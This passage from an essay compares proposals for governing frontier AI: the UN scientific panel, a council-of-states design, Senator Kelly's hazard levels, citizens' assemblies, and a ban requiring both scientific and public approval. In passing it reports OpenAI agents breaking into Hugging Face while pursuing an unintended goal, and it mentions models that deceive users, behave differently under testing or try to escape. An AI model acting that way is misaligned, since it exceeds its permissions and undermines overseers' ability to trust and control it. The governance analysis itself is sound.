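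The members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended the final 40, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on them, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Newsday reported that only Paraguay voted no with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. If the assembly had used the Conference on Disarmament's consensus rule, the American objection alone could have blocked the appointments.

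The panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

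On 21 September the panel published its first brief, about how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had occurred together outside a laboratory, in a real system: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. A government that read the brief would know more about the danger, but would still have to decide whether OpenAI should be allowed to train its next model.

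The panel's lack of power helps explain its independence. The UN does not review or approve its findings, and governments would be unlikely to give that freedom to a body that could halt their companies' work. Even though the panel cannot do so, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide it, and richer countries fiercely opposed any such link, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

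The IPCC, by contrast, lets governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. Its reports take six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and its briefs come out even faster, though with less scientific scrutiny. In exchange for speed, the panel goes without government approval, so governments can disown its findings more easily than a climate summary they have approved.

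Critics have also questioned how independent the members are. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members, out of 40, whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The resolution that created the panel did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The IPCC leaves such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, to a meeting of all its member governments.

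A defender of the panel can reply that four members can't outvote 36, and that a panel without anyone from the industry would know less about the newest models. Those replies are reasonable for a body that only publishes reports, because scientists who disagree can publish their own, but they would be a poor defense of a committee that gave orders.

Definitions can also introduce bias. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the preliminary report defines AI with hardly any reference to the people who design and train it. He thinks this apparently neutral choice is political, because governments everywhere will use the report as a reference. If a report describes a model that deceives its users without mentioning that a company trained it in a way that rewarded deception, readers may ask how to control the model rather than the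 company.

### Separating the scientists from the states

Two earlier designs tried to secure both scientific independence and political support by making a different body responsible for each. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, in which Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that no single assessment could do everything governments needed. They wanted the UN to run a broad assessment in which every country could take part, while independent scientists wrote a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI.

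The world now has roughly this arrangement. Alongside the UN panel, a separate group of experts writes the *International AI Safety Report*, the successor to the interim report of 2024. But Bengio chairs that group and co-chairs the panel, so agreement between their reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* while states were still negotiating over the panel. They proposed a single organization with a committee of 15 to 20 experts and a council of 40 states elected by the General Assembly. The experts would draft an annual report, and the council would approve it.

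The voting rules would protect the experts' text. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes. Any 14 states could therefore stop the rest from weakening a finding. Approving the whole report would also take two-thirds, so 14 states could delay it too.

Morse and colleagues would exclude from the committee anyone who currently works for a government or company or receives substantial consulting fees from one, but would allow former employees. Four working groups would support the committee, and each could include up to three experts with ties to industry. A safety committee would similarly need a stricter rule for voting members than for advisers.

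They expected governments that had helped approve a report to take it more seriously. The danger is that 27 governments might agree to remove an embarrassing finding. But the working groups would publish their own reports as preliminary drafts before the council considered the final version, so outsiders could see what had been removed.

The same division can produce binding rules as well as reports. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, which Morse and colleagues cite as a model, an expert commission helps develop technical standards for flying, and a council of 36 states adopts them by a two-thirds vote. Scientists could likewise draft a rule for an AI waiting period and let states decide its length. But a state can depart from an aviation standard if it notifies the organization, and a country allowed to do the same with the waiting period could keep training AI.

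The UN eventually appointed 40 experts and left governments to discuss the findings among themselves, rather than setting up a council of states.

### Senator Kelly's hazard levels

An arrangement inside one country can go further, because the country already has agencies with legal powers. In November 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed one for the United States in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. A group of federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each. The group would include the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies. The group would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

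Kelly draws partly on the system of biosafety levels. A laboratory that works with harmless bacteria is at level 1 and needs little more than standard good practice and a sink for washing hands. One that works with Ebola is at level 4, where the staff may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The more dangerous the germ, the stricter the rules, and a laboratory can't choose easier rules to save time.

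Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. While a model was still in training, they would test whether the safeguards matched the danger. The Pentagon already keeps staff inside its contractors' factories to watch weapons being made.

If the company training the research model could no longer follow what the model did, although the model's hazard level required it to, the examiners would know within days, much sooner than an outside auditor who came once a year. Kelly does not say whether they could then stop the training run themselves or would have to ask someone else to. He discusses penalties mainly for AI in military and intelligence work, where companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

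Sorting models by how dangerous they are is harder than sorting germs. Ebola virus stays about as dangerous from one week to the next, and biologists have seen what it does to people. A model may gain abilities when somebody connects it to new tools, and it may behave differently during a test. Kelly would handle this by checking the levels against real incidents and keeping examiners on site. That should work reasonably well for cyberattacks, because there are now many examples. But the agencies would have far fewer incidents of loss of control to learn from, and they would have to choose safeguards for systems nobody had built.

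The agencies would also be choosing how much risk Americans should accept. Kelly limits the examiners to national security and keeps them out of business decisions, but a 60-day delay is both a safety precaution and a business decision. People who are waiting for a cure, or who fear for their jobs, take part in his scheme only through their representatives in Congress. If Congress passed the framework as a law and set the most important limits itself, the framework could have a legitimacy that a self-appointed committee would lack.

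Such a law might be popular. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Congress would still need to plan for the agencies missing their deadline. A default rule of the kind Kornbluh wants, applied automatically after six months, would give the companies a reason to want the standards finished.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say they modeled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin argues that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI companies' body would have specialists to write its rules but no overseer to reject weak ones.

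### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang would let ordinary people choose the pace of AI development through a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity. The assembly would work alongside the outside evaluators, who could report whether a developer was keeping to that pace. Landemore and Tang see the race as a stag hunt, so they would rely on trust between developers rather than force.

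If a lottery drew 1,000 people in proportion to population, about 175 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Such a group would be far more representative than any committee of experts. But people from countries with no frontier developer would hold most of the seats, and the US government might refuse to let them decide how fast American companies can develop AI. Members from authoritarian countries might fear punishment at home for their votes, which is a reason to keep individual votes secret.

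An assembly has to be fairly large to reflect the public reliably. If 55% of the world's people wanted a slowdown, supporters would lack a majority in about 18% of random groups of 100, but in fewer than 0.1% of random groups of 1,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could bring far more people into a deliberation than the tens or hundreds who usually take part.

But adding people doesn't correct the bias that arises when people with certain views are more likely to accept the invitation. If half the public worried about AI and they were twice as likely to accept as everyone else, they would fill two-thirds of the seats however large the assembly was. Organizers can reduce this bias by asking volunteers for their views on AI and choosing members so that the mix matches the public's.

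Speed is another difficulty. In Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, the argument for choosing people by lot came when the most extreme forecasts still left several years to organize it. By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be enough time for a full set of national assemblies leading to a global one. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed three stages instead:

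- Chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and never do, and produce a draft statement within months.
- Smaller groups would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems moderating.
- National assemblies and referendums would follow, and a global assembly would confirm, change or replace the result.

The first stage would be quick because ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June. But it would depend on the companies whose conduct the public was supposed to judge. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. A model that summarized the public's answers might move them towards its own. Using several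 models would make their differences visible, as Landemore suggests, but a few companies would still control them all.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but has gained influence over decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chips. Those penalties are serious, but the countries that control the research and chips would have to impose them, and these include countries whose companies the public may want to slow down.

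*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends that assemblies set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly would be badly suited to deciding at short notice whether to stop a particular training run, but it could decide in advance that officials may halt a run for up to 30 days if a model tries to escape, and that any longer halt needs a vote. Officials could then act at once, and outsiders could tell whether they had exceeded their authority.

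Cristina Lafont's objection to blind deference still applies if a citizens' assembly has the last word, since everyone else has to obey people they did not choose. Ireland avoided this problem on abortion by holding a referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair met in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution, and 66% of voters then approved the change. Holding a referendum on every AI model would be absurd, but a single country could reasonably hold one on the general limits.

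### What citizens have decided after hearing evidence

Citizens have already weighed some of the trade-offs in AI. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two juries that researchers in Britain organized in 2019. Each jury had 18 people, who spent five days hearing and discussing evidence. They had to choose between AI systems that made fewer mistakes and systems that could explain their decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

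The participants distinguished between cases and could explain why, so they evidently didn't just favor whatever sounded safest. Those abilities are much of what setting a standard requires. But 36 people in two English cities can't represent world opinion, and a mistaken diagnosis harms one patient at a time, while a mistake with superintelligent AI could harm many people at once.

Companies have run larger exercises, which Landemore lists.

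| Organizer and date | People who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500, in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each time, in several countries | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data storage |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model |
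| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries | How they use AI and what they hope for |

Only Meta's forums had people deliberate in small groups. An AI interviewed each of the 81,000 Claude users, who probably like AI more than most people do. Anthropic trained a model on the principles the 1,000 Americans chose, and it was less biased in some respects than the company's standard model. Public participation therefore didn't make the product worse, although the argument for a single expert body might lead one to expect that it would.

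These subjects did not include whether the company should slow down. The organizers could also ignore the results. In January 2026, a small team at Anthropic rewrote Claude's principles with advice from a few outside experts. Governments also set aside the public's recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but he rejected some of them and parliament weakened others.

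The nearest precedent for a decision to halt or continue comes from nuclear power. In 2017 a new South Korean government that wanted to phase out nuclear energy suspended work on two partly built reactors and promised to respect the verdict of a citizens' panel. The panel's 471 members studied the arguments for about a month, ending with a three-day meeting. At the start, 37% wanted to resume construction, 28% wanted to stop it, and 36% were undecided. When they had to choose at the end, 59.5% voted to resume and 40.5% to stop. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run.

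The government resumed construction, although it had come to office wanting to stop it. The process took about three months, so public deliberation need not take years. Many participants began without an opinion and formed one after hearing both sides, a change that an ordinary poll would have missed.

Korea's panel had an easier subject than a global assembly on AI would have. Engineers had decades of experience with reactors, and one government could carry out the verdict. AI systems might also help develop more capable ones while the assembly deliberated, a risk the unfinished reactors did not pose. A three-month halt to a training run would be useful only if competitors stopped as well.

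Campaigners are trying to give citizens a regular place in international discussions. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to feed into the UN's dialogue, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next dialogue. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) described a permanent global assembly that organizers were setting up, with climate as its first subject. If that assembly lasts, one on AI would not have to recruit and train its staff from scratch.

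### Requiring both scientific and public approval

In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute proposed banning superintelligence until both scientists and the public approve. Either group could keep the ban in place by withholding its approval.

Suppose scientists would wrongly approve 5% of dangerous systems and wrongly reject 5% of safe ones, while the public would make each mistake 20% of the time. If both groups have to approve a system and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous systems get through (5% × 20%). But the share of safe systems blocked rises to 24%, because either group can reject one by mistake.

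Compared with leaving the decision to scientists, the double condition lets through 4 fewer of every 100 dangerous systems and blocks 19 more of every 100 safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is and how many proposed systems are dangerous. If half are dangerous, the double condition is better when approving a dangerous system is more than 4.75 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If only one in ten is dangerous, approving a dangerous system has to be more than about 43 times as bad. Someone who expects a dangerous superintelligence to kill everyone will easily accept either ratio.

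The gain in safety disappears if people believe whatever scientists tell them. The public would then approve the same dangerous systems the scientists approved, and the share getting through would return to 5%. Public approval would still matter for legitimacy, because people would have agreed to take the risk.

A long ban is gridlock only if most scientists and most of the public would rather go ahead but still can't. If most people don't want superintelligence and nobody builds it, the rule has produced the outcome they wanted.

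The ban could become permanent because the threshold for scientific agreement is too high. If the threshold were 90% of AI researchers, and 15% of them would never accept any argument that superintelligence was safe, the ban would be permanent even if everybody else was convinced. AI researchers currently disagree about how likely extinction is, so they are nowhere near agreeing that superintelligence would be safe.

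The scientific condition may also be impossible to meet if the only convincing evidence would come from a working superintelligence. Nobody could collect that evidence until governments lifted the ban, and they couldn't lift it without the evidence. One solution is to apply the condition in steps, so that scientists would have to agree only that the next level of ability was safe, based on what they had learned from the previous one. This resembles Kelly's hazard levels, with a public vote added at the most important ones.

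If each country's public held a separate veto, approval would become very unlikely, because any one of them could block it. A single worldwide vote would avoid this, but a country that voted no might have to live with a risk it had rejected.

Support can also change over time. If scientists agreed in half of all years and the public independently approved in half, both conditions would hold in only a quarter of years. Letting each approval last several years would make overlap more likely, but a model might change considerably between the two approvals.

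Supporters of the statement can answer most of these complaints by pointing out that deadlock leaves the ban in place. They consider this the safe outcome because people could lift the ban later but could not reverse human extinction. This reply is strong for anyone who thinks the danger is large, but it will not satisfy a patient who would die during the delay, or a government that expects a rival to break the ban in secret.

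This arrangement also assumes that a ban already exists. Whom the two conditions protect depends on which side has to meet them. Today companies may build superintelligence unless somebody stops them. If governments required scientific agreement and strong public support before *imposing* a ban, the same conditions would protect the developers, and disagreement among scientists would count in their favor.

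Somebody would also have to declare that the conditions had been met. A government in a hurry could pick a favorable poll, gather some agreeable scientists and announce that it had public support and scientific agreement. Companies could spend billions on advertising to win public support, and hire many of the scientists whose agreement they needed. Naming in advance the bodies that would judge whether the conditions were met would make this harder. The UN's panel could publish its members' views on whether a system was safe, and a referendum or a large citizens' assembly could measure public support. The panel's current mandate would have to change, since publishing those views would come close to telling governments what to do.

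None of these arrangements could by itself compel an unwilling great power. Kelly's framework would have legal force, but only in the United States. The worldwide arrangements would rely on governments to carry out what scientists or citizens had concluded.

| Arrangement | Who assesses the risk | Who sets the standard | Who decides a case | Who enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Each government | Each government | Each government |
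| Oxford design | 15 to 20 experts, whose report 40 states approve | Each government | Each government | Each government |
| Kelly's framework | Federal agencies and examiners | Federal agencies | Examiners, though their power to stop training is unclear | Examiners, and courts where companies are liable |
| Global citizens' assembly | Outside evaluators | Citizens chosen by lot | Evaluators report whether a developer is keeping the pace | Nobody directly; developers comply if they trust one another |
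| Statement of October 2025 | Scientists | Governments, by adopting the ban and its two conditions | Scientists and the public, who must both approve | Governments |
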